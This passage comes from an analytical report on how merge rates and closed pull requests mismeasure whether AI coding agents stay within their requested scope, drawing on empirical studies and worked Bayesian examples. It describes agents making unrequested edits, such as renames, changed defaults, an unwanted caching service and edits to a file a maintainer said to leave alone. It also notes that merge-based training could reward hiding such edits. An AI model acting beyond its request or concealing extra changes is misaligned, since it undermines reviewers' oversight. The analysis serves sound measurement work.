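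## Why closed pull requests do not measure overreach either

A pull request closed without merging does not show that the agent overreached. Anyone who reads a merge rate as a measure of obedience assumes roughly that it does, just as a merge shows that the agent stayed in scope, because the rate counts every unmerged closure against the agent. A closure can look like better evidence than a merge, since somebody decided against the change and may have written down why.

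Several groups of researchers have read failed agentic pull requests to find out why they failed. Overreach is seldom the stated reason. But people often close a pull request without giving a reason, so overreach could be common or almost absent in these studies' samples.

### The reasons people gave

Watanabe and colleagues examined all 92 failed agentic pull requests in their Claude Code sample. The other samples come from AIDev. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) took 109 failed pull requests from each of five agents and another 109 from people, 654 in all. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) selected 600, of which 562 were still accessible.

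Two studies covered only bug fixes. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, read 326 pull requests. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 and excluded Codex because they could not reliably identify its contributions. The remaining sample is the 353 rejected cases that Peralta and colleagues coded alongside their merged ones.

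| Study | Closures coded | Duplicate or superseded | Inactivity | Technical failure | Size or unwanted additions | No stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 31.2%, including inactivity and other workflow causes | Counted with duplicates | 35.7% | No category | 33.1% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 25.3% | Mostly in the last column | 23.7% | 4.3% | 40.6% |
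| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes | 22.1% | 9.2% | 38.7% | No category | 8.6% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes | 5.9% | 17.3% | 13.4% | No category | 49.3% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 64.1% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 9.2% | 7.5% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 69.0% |

The columns are approximate because they group the studies' own categories. "Technical failure" covers wrong, incomplete or badly designed code and failed builds or tests. The rows do not add up to 100% because the table omits smaller categories. The last row covers only agentic pull requests. The figure people usually quote, 67.9% with no stated reason, also includes human pull requests.

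Three of the studies have a category for size or unwanted additions, and it accounts for 1.5% to 4.3% of their closures. The other three have no such category, so they would have had to count a maintainer's complaint about extra edits under another heading.

The silence is not a special response to agents. Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason for 62.4% of the human pull requests either.

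### Why the categories do not line up

Across the six samples, the share of technical failures ranges from 2% to 39%, and the share with no stated reason ranges from 9% to 69%. Five of the samples come from the same dataset, so much of this spread probably comes from how the researchers sorted the closures.

The studies differed most in what they accepted as evidence of why a pull request was closed. If the date-parsing pull request failed an automated check and the developer closed it without comment, Nakashima and colleagues would class the reason as unknown, because they looked for reasons in the review discussion, which would be empty. Peralta and colleagues accepted a failing check as evidence that the agent had failed.

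The share of Codex's closed pull requests without a reason for closure varied widely between studies. It was 82.6% in Nakashima and colleagues' sample, 35.4% in Peralta and colleagues', and 4.4% in the bug fixes that Alam and colleagues read. In those bug fixes, they attributed 54.9% of Codex's closures to failing tests.

The mix of agents in a sample also affects how many closures are put down to inactivity. Devin automatically closes pull requests that have been inactive for seven days. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, inactivity explained 32.1% of Devin's closures and no more than 3.7% of any other agent's. Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex, which gave Devin more weight and helps explain why they found so much inactivity. Ehsani and colleagues put every pull request without meaningful human interaction into one category, whether a timer or a person had closed it.

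Studies can also classify similar events differently. One maintainer told Copilot that the team "went a different way". Abujadallah and colleagues filed this comment under "wrong approach", which they count as a problem with the agent's implementation. Watanabe and colleagues had a category for cases where a project chooses another solution, shown in the "duplicate" column.

The most serious limitation for measuring overreach is that these studies generally gave each closure one main reason. In a pull request to a PyTorch testing project, a reviewer complained that Claude Code's work contained hallucinations and "new CSS changes", and that it broke the interface. Watanabe and colleagues classed this as introducing bugs. That is a sensible main reason, but the totals leave out the CSS changes, which may well have been extra edits.

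Qi and colleagues describe a case with the same problem. Devin had to speed up repeated page lookups in a jQuery calendar plugin. It changed one source file, but also committed the rebuilt script, a compressed copy and a source map. Those files may have been unnecessary, or the project may expect contributors to include them. Devin's account closed the pull request after seven days of inactivity, so nobody had to decide whether the files belonged in it.

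Even with fixed categories, the people classifying cases often disagreed. The two who classified the 92 Claude Code cases agreed on 68.5% before discussing the rest. Abujadallah and colleagues needed a third person to look at 93 of their 306 cases.

### How much overreach the silence could hide

In the 92-case sample, maintainers closed three pull requests as too large, and 59 had no stated reason. If none of the 59 closures had anything to do with scope, the scope-related share is

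3 / 92 = 3.3%

If all of them did, it is

(3 + 59) / 92 = 67.4%

The data fit any share between about 3% and 67%. The same calculation for the other two studies with a suitable category gives ranges that are nearly as wide:

| Study | Closest category to overreach | Closures in that category | Closures with no stated reason | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Too large | 3 of 92 | 59 | 3.3% to 67.4% |
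| Nakashima and colleagues, agentic only | Too large | 8 of 545 | 376 | 1.5% to 70.5% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | Unwanted feature | 24 of 562 | 228 | 4.3% to 44.8% |

Dropping the unexplained cases from the 92-case sample gives a share of 3 out of 33, or 9.1%, but this estimate assumes that people are equally likely to explain a closure whatever their reason. A maintainer who sees 16,000 lines of changes for a three-line job may think the problem is too obvious to need explaining. Another may be more likely to comment on extra edits than on other problems, because the agent could remove the edits. Without knowing which habit is more common, there is no good way to choose a point in the range.

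Nakashima and colleagues offer rules for filtering out unexplained closures, such as removing pull requests that their own authors closed within seven days. These rules are useful for studying the reasons people give, but they can't show why the removed pull requests were closed.

The ranges also cover only the main reason for each closure. A pull request closed as a duplicate may also contain extra edits, so the share of failed pull requests with at least one extra edit could lie outside the range.

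"Too large" is itself only a rough stand-in for overreach. Three comments about size show why:

- A maintainer of SolveSpace, a design program, closed one pull request in favour of "smaller, more focused PRs".
- A contributor apologised for a large pull request and promised to "break this down into several smaller ones".
- A maintainer of BMAD-METHOD, a development framework, called one "a LOT to review" and asked for smaller ones.

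All three comments are about how the work was packaged, not about whether the agent did something nobody had requested. The same changes could have been welcome if the agent had split them into five pull requests. Moving a whole codebase to a new version of a library can take thousands of lines and stay in scope, while the new default for ambiguous dates is out of scope even though it takes only one line.

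The "unwanted feature" category doesn't isolate overreach either. Ehsani and colleagues include both the BMAD-METHOD comment and a pull request that a maintainer described as too old and already superseded.

Qi and colleagues included a "scope or noise" category when they sorted 480 failed performance fixes. They found no stated reason for 61%. The most common stated reasons were inactivity (9%), incorrect results or regressions (8%), a rejected design (6%), doubt about the benefit (6%) and a superseding change (5%). Scope is not among these, so its share was presumably no more than about 5%, far smaller than the share with no stated reason.

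Security work has the same gap. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that most closures came with no feedback or followed inactivity, and that complaints about size were less common than in general samples.

### Several answers to one issue

An agent can do exactly what somebody asked and still have its pull request closed because another one got there first. With the date library, it might happen like this:

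1. A user reports that `read_date` rejects 29 February 2024.
2. One developer assigns the issue to Copilot. Another types "fix it" to Codex. A user who needs the fix for their own work asks Claude Code.
3. Each agent works on its own branch, and none of the three people knows about the others.
4. All three pull requests arrive within an hour.
5. The library needs only one leap-year fix, so a maintainer merges one pull request and closes the other two.

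Suppose the maintainer picks the first one to pass the automated checks:

| Pull request | Edits | In scope? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The fix and its test | Yes | Closed as a duplicate |
| B | The fix, its test, the rename and the new date default | No | Merged |
| C | The fix and its test | Yes | Closed as a duplicate |

Only one of the three pull requests was merged, and it came from the agent that went out of scope. The two agents that stayed in scope had theirs closed, so treating the merge as a sign of discipline and the closures as signs of overreach would misjudge all three. A developer could produce the same record by giving the task to three agents and keeping the result they liked best.

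Popular projects attract many duplicate pull requests. Greptile, which sells AI code review, found that more than ten people had independently tried to add the same search provider to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and four of them used the same title. Six people had separately fixed the same bug in another search feature, and two of them submitted identical titles 94 minutes apart. Greptile suggests that people who give the same agents the same prompts will get similar contributions. That sounds plausible, although a conspicuous bug in a popular project would attract several fixes anyway.

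Alam and colleagues checked for duplicates by following discussions and linked issues until they found a merged pull request that had resolved the problem. Duplication was the most common reason for closure in their study, and it accounted for 47 of the 148 Copilot cases (32%).

In one example, an agent proposed a fix for a specific error in how Orleans, a framework for distributed applications, stores JSON values. The project closed the agent's pull request after merging another called "Improve support for serializing System.Text.Json types". Judging only by the titles, the agent's pull request was the narrower of the two.

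Sometimes an agent's work enters the project even though its pull request was closed. A maintainer of PyGraphistry, a library for visualising networks, closed an agentic pull request because another pull request had combined all the changes to the same feature. The closed pull request counts as a failure in a merge rate, even if every line of the agent's code is now in the project.

Older kinds of automation have long had the same problem. Many projects use simple bots to update the outside libraries they depend on. A bot that only changes version numbers can hardly overreach, but its pull request is no longer useful if a newer version comes out before anyone merges it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that projects merged bots' pull requests 26 to 30 percentage points less often than people's, mostly for this reason.

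### Timers, experiments and lost sessions

In other cases, nobody judged the change. Devin proposed a faster way to load the availability page in Cal.com, a scheduling application, and no person commented. Almost nine days later, Devin's account posted that it was closing the pull request for inactivity, then closed it. Qi and colleagues found 37 performance fixes that ended with this message, including 26 on which no person had commented.

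Some pull requests were closed as planned because they were never meant to be merged. Five of the 92 Claude Code cases existed only to trigger automated checks. Another pull request in Nakashima and colleagues' sample was, its author said, "just an experiment" to see how Copilot would handle the task.

Abujadallah and colleagues also attribute 23 closures to failures of the agent or its service, such as a Devin session that became unreachable, and three more to usage limits. This group includes pull requests with no commits, which lower an agent's merge rate even though a pull request without changes cannot contain an extra edit.

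### Closures under project policy

A project can also reject an agent's work because of how it was produced or submitted. Suppose the date library bans AI-written contributions. The agent makes only the leap-year fix and test the developer asked for, and the commit names the agent as a co-author. A maintainer sees that line, links to the policy and closes the pull request without reading the code.

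Outright bans are fairly unusual among projects with a written policy. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 2,000 popular GitHub projects and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies on AI contributions. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code and 14.9% (about 42) forbade it.

Projects that allow AI contributions often set conditions. Hora (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found 118 policies among 1,000 popular projects. Of these, 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required a person to take part in the contribution. A project that allows AI can therefore close a pull request because the developer forgot the disclosure, even if the fix stayed in scope.

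Rust and LLVM, two large projects that build tools for programmers, have strict rules about changes generated by language models. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that Rust accepts such changes only if contributors disclose them and they are "pre-arranged, noncritical, high-quality, well-tested, and well-reviewed". Reviewers may close any others "no questions asked". An agent that fixes only the bug it was asked to fix can therefore still have its pull request closed if nobody arranged the work beforehand.

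LLVM bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. When a pull request is closed under this rule, the agent may also have overreached. If the developer told the agent only to prepare a fix and it opened a pull request on its own, it went beyond its instructions. If the developer told it to submit the fix, the agent followed its instructions and the developer broke the rule. The closed pull request can look the same in both cases.

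Pull requests can also be closed for legal reasons that have nothing to do with which lines the agent changed. Some projects ask every contributor to sign an agreement about the rights to their code. Ehsani and colleagues found four closures over licensing or ownership, including one at Netdata, a monitoring tool, where a maintainer asked for a signed agreement. They describe this as a requirement that current agents cannot satisfy.

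A project may also reserve simple issues, such as the leap-year bug, for newcomers, who learn how the project works by fixing them. If an agent fixes the bug, the maintainers may close the pull request because they wanted a person to have the practice.

Maintainers do not always need a written rule to close a pull request. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. At Uptime Kuma, another monitoring tool, a maintainer closed one after refusing to review AI-generated code. In cases at Flask, a web framework, and pandas, a data analysis library, the only reason maintainers gave was that the pull request looked AI-generated. The study's categories also include violations of a project's AI policy and of its general contribution rules.

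These closures are rare in the six coded samples. Distrust of AI-generated code was the main reason in one of the 92 Claude Code cases and one of the 545 cases in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. Policy closures could well be more common now, because all six samples contain only pull requests from before August 2025, while the two surveys of policies appeared in 2026.

AIDev also naturally leaves out projects that prohibit AI-generated pull requests, as Yoshioka and colleagues point out. Some of these projects probably still appear in the dataset, since people can submit such pull requests despite a ban. But to the extent that they are excluded, AIDev's merge rates describe projects that were at least willing to consider agents' work. Including the others would lower the merge rate even if agents behaved exactly the same way.

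### The same two lines, closed and merged

A case from crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, comes close to a controlled comparison. Devin opened a pull request that deleted two lines of code which, according to its description, put tool results into a prompt twice. Two minutes later, a maintainer's account posted one of the project's usual AI-written reviews. Nobody approved the pull request, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days.

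Four weeks later, a developer opened a pull request that deleted the same two lines. Another contributor approved it after seven minutes, and the developer merged it 14 minutes after opening it.

The change was the same in both pull requests, so neither outcome shows whether it went beyond the request. If deleting those lines was in scope, Devin's pull request was closed even though it stayed in scope. If deleting them was out of scope, the project merged an out-of-scope change once a person proposed it.

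The comparison is imperfect because the developer may have asked a colleague for a quick review, or the team may have understood the problem better after those four weeks. But Qi and colleagues found the same pattern for the project's two other agentic performance fixes. Each stalled under the bot's account, and the project merged the same deletion from a human author. This fits their wider finding that agents' pull requests mostly fall behind people's at the approval step.

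Merge rates may also depend on whether people know that an agent was involved. In the study of infrastructure code (files that describe servers and cloud services), projects merged pull requests with a disclosed agent 10.4 percentage points less often than human ones. When the agent was not disclosed, the gap was 4.0 points. The two groups may differ in other ways, and Claude's merge rates with and without disclosure differed by only 1.5 points (one was 89.8% and the other 88.3%).

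A project's past treatment of agents is a strong guide to what it will do next. Qi and colleagues grouped performance fixes by how many earlier agentic pull requests the project had merged:

| Share of earlier agentic pull requests merged | Share of new performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | 33% |
| Between 40% and 90% | 57% |
| More than 90% | 84% |

Adding this history to the model of which fixes succeed improved it more than adding any group of features describing the fix itself. Some projects may get better work from agents than others, so the pattern does not prove that maintainers ignore quality. But an agent that behaves identically everywhere could have a merge rate of 33% or 84% depending on which projects its users work on.

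### When maintainers do refuse extra changes

Maintainers sometimes close a pull request because of overreach. Ehsani and colleagues report that maintainers often ask for small, focused changes and discourage agents from mixing substantial work with unrelated edits. They also classed nine closures as misalignment, where the agent misunderstood or repeatedly failed to follow a reviewer's explicit instructions. For example, a maintainer might reasonably close a pull request after asking three times for the old date default to be restored without success.

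One of the clearer examples comes from GitButler, a program for managing code changes. Its branch list looked up the user's name and email address separately for every branch. To fix this, Copilot wrote a new caching service and used it in four other files. The pull request changed 188 lines of program code, only 13 of them deletions. Six of the service's 14 methods existed only to satisfy an interface that the same pull request had introduced. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes, explaining that "the query system has caching built in".

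The project's maintainers plainly did not want the service, but it is harder to tell whether it was out of scope, because that depends on the request. If somebody had asked Copilot to stop the repeated lookups, a cache was a clumsy way to do that, but if they had asked it to use the existing query system, the new service went beyond the request.

Qi and colleagues tested more systematically whether failed fixes contain more of this kind of surplus. They took 40 pairs of performance fixes, each with one merged and one failed fix by the same agent in the same project. A Claude Opus model compared the fixes in each pair without seeing which one was merged. It judged that the failed fix added more machinery, such as new caches, options and helper modules, in 25 pairs, and the merged fix in nine.

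One pair of fixes came from a graphics extension for the game Skyrim. The merged fix added seven lines and deleted six, so that one update ran only when needed. The failed fix added 123 lines across ten files to store values the program could already look up. When a reviewer asked what this would save in practice, Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The pull request closed four hours after it opened.

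This is evidence that closed pull requests tend to contain more excess than merged ones, at least for performance fixes. It also fits the Transformers sample, where a smaller share of the closed pull requests than of the merged ones matched their issue exactly. But the judge was a model, and it looked at the final version of each merged fix, from which reviewers may already have removed some machinery. There were also nine pairs in which the fix with more machinery was the one merged.

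Failed fixes were no more likely than merged ones to show other signs of surplus, namely lock files (which record exact library versions), generated files or documentation. An agent can easily include these by accident, though some projects require them.

Counting closed pull requests also misses overreach that reviewers correct before a merge. In the date library, a reviewer who notices the new default will probably have it removed instead of closing the pull request, because users still need the leap-year fix. As reviewers get better at catching overreach that is easy to remove, more of the merged pull requests will be ones in which overreach was corrected.

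## How far a merge should move an estimate of scope

A merge is evidence that an agent stayed in scope only to the extent that maintainers merge in-scope pull requests at a higher rate than overreaching ones. Bayes' rule shows how much a merge should change an estimate of scope, given three inputs: the share of all pull requests that are in scope, the chance that maintainers merge an in-scope one, and the chance that they merge an overreaching one. Published studies of agentic pull requests do not report these inputs, so the worked examples below use invented ones.

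### One merge under real review

Suppose 1,000 agentic pull requests go to reviewers who read them properly. The agent stayed in scope in 700 of them and made extra edits in the other 300. The reviewers merge 85% of the first group and 50% of the second.

| | In scope | Overreaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Merged | 595 | 150 | 745 |
| Closed | 105 | 150 | 255 |

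Of the 745 merged pull requests, 595 (about 80%) are in scope. A merge therefore raises the estimated probability that a single pull request is in scope from 70% to 80%, and a closure lowers it to 41%.

Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols. Let S mean that the pull request is in scope and M that somebody merged it, and read P(S | M) as "the probability of S, given M":

P(S | M) = P(M | S) × P(S) / [P(M | S) × P(S) + P(M | not S) × P(not S)]

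= 0.85 × 0.70 / (0.85 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.595 / 0.745 ≈ 0.80

Only the ratio of the two merge probabilities matters. This is called the likelihood ratio, and here it is 0.85 / 0.50 = 1.7. The odds that the agent stayed in scope start at 7 to 3, and a merge multiplies them by 1.7. If the ratio is 1, a merge doesn't change the odds.

You can't work out how often agents stay in scope from a merge rate alone, because the merge rate depends on three unknowns: the share of pull requests that are in scope, the merge rate for those, and the merge rate for the rest. The merge rate in the example is 74.5%, but it would be the same if only 30% of the pull requests were in scope and reviewers merged 85% of those and 70% of the rest. Treating Claude Code's 83.8% as a lower bound on its in-scope rate means assuming that maintainers never merge an extra edit, which sets the third unknown to zero.

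A sample of pull requests from Transformers, reported by Altunhan and colleagues, gives some idea of the likelihood ratio. Of the 194 pull requests, 164 (85%) contained no changes unrelated to their issue. Among the 163 that were merged, the share was somewhere between 82% and 95%. A merge in that project should therefore have moved the estimate by somewhere between three percentage points down and eleven up. The sample did not single out agents' work.

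The ratio probably also differs between agents. Gong and colleagues measured whether descriptions match the code, which is not the same as scope, but their data allow the same calculation. Maintainers merged 87.2% of Codex's pull requests without a serious mismatch and 62.5% of those with one, a ratio of 1.4. For Copilot the figures were 59.4% and 3.4%, a ratio of about 17, probably because many of the mismatched pull requests were unfinished drafts. Using one agent's ratio for the other would therefore produce a large error.

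### Adding merges that nobody checked

Now suppose the same agents open another 3,000 pull requests, again with 70% in scope, in places where developers merge 95% of pull requests without checking their scope. These 3,000 make up three quarters of all the pull requests.

| | In scope, submitted | Overreaching, submitted | In scope, merged | Overreaching, merged | Share of merges in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
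| Reviewed | 700 | 300 | 595 | 150 | 79.9% |
| Unchecked | 2,100 | 900 | 1,995 | 855 | 70.0% |
| Together | 2,800 | 1,200 | 2,590 | 1,005 | 72.0% |

A merge picked at random from this mixture raises the estimate only from 70% to 72%, even though the merge rate has risen from 74.5% to 89.9%. A reader who took the higher rate as a sign that the agent stayed in scope more often would become more confident when each merge is in fact weaker evidence of that.

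The invented three quarters can't be replaced with the 77.51% from Yoshioka and colleagues, which is the share of merged agentic pull requests in their data that submitters merged themselves. The calculation needs a share of all pull requests, merged or not, and the two shares can differ widely. If half of all pull requests were unchecked and 95% of those were merged, while reviewers merged only 30% of the other half, the unchecked half would make up 76% of the merges. The missing cases can't be counted either, because a pull request closed without merging has no merger, and GitHub does not record who would have merged it. Some self-merged pull requests may also have been checked.

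The mixture is unnecessary if the route of a particular merge is known. In the example, an unchecked merge leaves the estimate at 70%, and a reviewed one raises it to 80%.

### How a ranking of agents can reverse

The route matters even more when comparing two agents. In a second invented example, developers mostly merge agent A's work themselves without checking its scope, while agent B's work mostly goes to outside reviewers. The merge probabilities for each route are the same as before.

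| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| In scope when submitted | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Unchecked, then merged | 855 of 900 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Reviewed, then merged | 71 of 100 (71%) | 702 of 900 (78%) |
| Merge rate | 92.6% | 79.7% |
| In scope among merged | 564 of 926 (61%) | 688 of 797 (86%) |

Agent A's merge rate is 13 points higher than Agent B's, and Agent A overreaches twice as often. Agent B does at least as well on each route, but its overall merge rate is lower because most of its work takes the harder route. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

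Pooling data from several agents can reverse a comparison between their pull requests. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AIDev's pull requests with and without a co-author line in their commits. Maintainers merged 53.8% of those with the line and 79.8% of those without, so having a human co-author appeared to lower the chance of a merge. But for four of the five agents taken separately, pull requests with the line were merged more often. The overall result came almost entirely from Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and hardly ever used the line. In a larger release of the dataset, *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found that the merge rate was 21.8 percentage points lower for pull requests with the line. Without Codex, it was 23.7 points higher.

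Separating the results by agent still left other differences that could distort the comparison. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Devin's pull requests with the line had a merge rate 33.5 points higher than those without it, but the gap shrank to 1.6 points in comparisons within the same project. More than half of Copilot's pull requests without the line were drafts marked as work in progress. The paper advises against publishing merge rates that pool several agents.

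Adjusting for differences between projects can also change how agents rank. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) counted closed pull requests in popular Python projects. Codex had 5,451 of 6,057 merged (90%), and Claude Code had 166 of 219 (76%). They then fitted a model that accounts for how readily each project merges pull requests, and estimated that in a typical project the merge rate would be 84.3% for Claude Code and 73.5% for Codex.

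The study shows that Codex's 14-point lead in the raw counts depends on where people use it. It does not show that Claude Code is better, because the second gap is not statistically significant. The adjustment also cannot correct for differences in how developers within one project check their agents' work, which may be large.

### The same tool at 83.8% and 61%

The merge rate for the same tool can differ by more than 20 points depending on the sample. Watanabe and colleagues found that maintainers had merged 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests. In Peralta and colleagues' data, the figure is 130 of 213, or 61%. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.9%.

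| Study | Claude Code pull requests | Merged | Which projects | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 567 closed | 83.8% | At least 10 stars | Opened February to April 2025, with a matching human pull request by the same author |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 219 closed | 75.8% | Python, more than 100 stars | Collected up to November 2025 |
| Pinna and colleagues | 139 closed | 71.9% | Over 100 stars, permissive licence | Review or comment from another account |
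| Yu, Liu and Zhang | 1,942, some still open | 65.4% | More than 100 stars | Open ones count as unmerged |
| Peralta and colleagues | 213 closed | 61.0% | At least 500 stars | Described as human-reviewed |

Peralta and colleagues kept only cases that people had reviewed. Across all five agents, this filter removed about 15% of the unmerged pull requests and only 9% of the merged ones, so the merge rate rose slightly, from 61% to 63%. Unless the filter affected Claude Code very differently, it is not the main cause of the gap between the first row and the last.

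One possible explanation is popularity, since a project with 500 stars may get more contributions from strangers and be stricter with them. Another is that the first study's matching leaves only developers who also contributed to the same project without the agent, and such people often have permission to merge. The studies also cover different periods and identify Claude Code's work in different ways. The published totals do not separate these effects.

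The merge rate depends noticeably on how open pull requests are counted. In the data that Yu, Liu and Zhang used, 8.3% of the pull requests were still open. Counting those as unmerged gives a merge rate of 67.6% for all agents together, while leaving them out gives about 74%.

Other agents' merge rates also vary by sample. Copilot's average is 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) and 68% in Pinna and colleagues' sample. Cursor and Codex both have a rate of 71% in Peralta and colleagues' data, but Cursor is 36 points behind Codex in the Python projects. A merge rate is close to meaningless without its sample, even as a measure of acceptance.

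Yu, Liu and Zhang also trained a model to predict merges and measured how much worse its predictions became when they scrambled one kind of information at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scrambling the agents' identities lowered the score by only 0.008, while scrambling the number of earlier pull requests in the project lowered it by 0.071. The 0.008 drop somewhat understates the agent's importance, because the model also had data on whether the names on the commits looked like bots or people, which partly identifies the agent.

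### What the agents were asked to do

Some kinds of work are easier to get merged. In the 7,156 pull requests that Pinna and colleagues studied, maintainers merged 84.0% of routine chores, 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements.

At those rates, an agent whose work is four-fifths documentation and one-fifth features would have a merge rate of 79%. With the proportions swapped, the same agent would have a rate of 69%. Agents do differ in their mix of work. Features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests in the sample, while bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's. Between the early and late parts of the period, the share of features in Claude Code's work rose by 18.4 points and the share of documentation fell by 23.0. That shift could lower its merge rate by three or four points even if the agent behaved as before.

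An agent's overall lead can disappear within one type of task. Maintainers merged 77.9% of Codex's pull requests and 61.6% of Devin's, but for tests Devin was slightly ahead, at 64.7% to 59.6%. Task mix does not fully explain Codex's overall lead, since Codex was far ahead on bug fixes (83.0% to 45.6%). Only six of the 64 comparisons between pairs of agents within a task type were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of those were for bug fixes.

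The higher merge rate for documentation does not show that agents stay in scope more often when they write it. Pinna and colleagues point out that reviewers may hold documentation to a lower standard. If so, reviewers would also merge more of the pull requests that overreach, and a merged documentation change would be weaker evidence than a merged feature that the agent stayed in scope.

### When a merge is strong evidence

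A merge can justify a large change in the estimate if the reviewer would very probably have refused an overreaching pull request. That takes a reviewer who did not run the agent, has the original request, compares every edit with it, and refuses extra edits even when they are good.

Suppose reviewers like this handle the first 1,000 pull requests. They still merge 85% of the in-scope ones but only 5% of the others, so 595 of the 610 merged pull requests, or 97.5%, are in scope. Each condition helps keep that 5% low. A reviewer who hasn't seen the request cannot know that nobody asked for the rename. A reviewer who has the request but judges only whether the code works will miss the new date default. A reviewer who notices both edits and likes them will merge them anyway. The developer who wrote the request could do the same check, but an outsider could not tell whether they had.

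A merge is evidence of how the agent behaved only if reviewers refuse a pull request by closing it. Suppose the same reviewers instead have the extra edits removed, and then merge 85% of those pull requests too. Nearly all the merged code is now in scope, but the agent's first submission was in scope in only 70% of the merged cases, the same share as before review.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a merge of this kind in instructor, a Python library. Devin changed a file that the maintainer wanted left alone. The maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all", and when the next revision still contained some of the changes, "just revert the whole thing". The merge came only after Devin complied. The merge is good evidence that the unwanted changes to that file were gone, and the comments are good evidence that Devin had made them.

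The same reviewer later merged another of Devin's pull requests with hardly any discussion. On its own, that merge would be weak evidence that Devin stayed in scope. It is stronger evidence because the reviewer had already refused an unwanted edit, which makes the silence less likely to mean indifference.

More review does not help if the reviewers are not checking scope. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tested a system in which one AI reviewer raises concerns about an agent's work and another challenges them. For one issue in astropy, an astronomy library, the agent working alone wrote a 24-line patch that passed the tests. With the reviewers involved, the patch grew to 32 lines and failed. One reviewer had asked what would happen if a user called a different function, the other did not object that this was outside the issue, and the agent wrote code for it. The paper classes the additions as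 unrequested. A merge after such a review would be evidence that the patch was scrutinized, but little evidence that the agent stayed in scope.

### When merge rate becomes a target

The calculations so far assume that nobody is trying to raise the merge rate. Once a team, or a company that sells agents, has a reason to raise it, the rate becomes an even worse guide to whether an agent stayed in scope. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful when people aim at it.

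There are plenty of ways to raise the rate without making agents any more obedient:

- Let developers merge their own agents' work. In the first example, sending three quarters of the pull requests down that route raised the rate by 15 points, with 30% of them overreaching throughout.
- Give the agent more documentation and fewer features.
- Use it mainly in projects that already merge most agents' work. Qi and colleagues found that such projects also merge a far larger share of new performance fixes.
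- Leave unpromising pull requests open, since the usual merge rate counts only closed ones.

A team may have good reasons to do any of these, and a high merge rate is worth having because closed pull requests waste maintainers' time. But a team that did all four could report a large improvement while its agents kept renaming helpers and changing date formats.

The effect could be stronger if developers used merges to train agents. This training adjusts a model so that it earns a higher score. If the score depended only on whether a maintainer merged the result, an extra edit that the reviewer liked would help raise it, and one that the reviewer missed would not lower it. Candour could even lower the score. Writing "I also changed how the library reads ambiguous dates, which you did not ask for" in the description gives the reviewer a reason to refuse the merge, while writing "improves date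 defaults" does not.

Watanabe and colleagues suggest a richer set of measures for training and evaluating agents, including the time to merge, the amount of rework and how well the documentation matches the code. Counting rework would help, because an agent would lose credit whenever a reviewer had to remove an extra edit. But the agent would lose nothing for extra edits that reviewers overlooked, and a short time to merge is easiest to achieve when nobody reviews the work. To reward an agent for staying in scope, the score would have to include a comparison of its edits with the request.

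## Reading scope directly

To find out how often agents stay in scope, somebody has to compare what they changed with what they were told to do. That takes four records for each pull request:

| Record | In the date example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | "`read_date` rejects 29 February in leap years, fix it" | Nobody can tell an unrequested rename from a requested cleanup |
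| The agent's first submitted revision | All four edits | Extra edits that a reviewer removed go uncounted |
| Later commits and their authors | The reviewer restores the old name and the old default | The agent gets the blame for a reviewer's additions, or the credit for their corrections |
| The net diff | The fix and its test | Nobody can tell which extra edits reached the project |

Comparing the request with the first revision shows whether the agent stayed in scope, and comparing it with the net diff shows whether the merged code did. In this example, only the merged code stayed in scope. Neither comparison covers corrections the developer made in the terminal, which only a session log would show.

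### A labelling procedure

1. Draw a random sample of merged pull requests and another of closed ones. For each merged one, note who merged it and who reviewed it.
2. Recover the request from a linked issue, a saved session or an instruction in the comments. If there isn't one, mark the request as unrecoverable and keep the case in the count.
3. Split the agent's first revision into blocks of changes and label each block as requested, needed, conventional or extra.
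4. Have a second person label the same blocks independently, and a third settle disagreements.
5. Follow each extra block through the later commits to see whether it reached the net diff and, if not, who removed it.
6. Report the share of cases with extra edits separately for merged and closed pull requests and for each type of review, along with the number of unrecoverable requests.

The agent's own description can't stand in for a missing request, because in the date example it would make both extra edits look requested.

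The four labels work like this:

| Label | Meaning | In the date library |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The request asks for it | The corrected leap-year rule |
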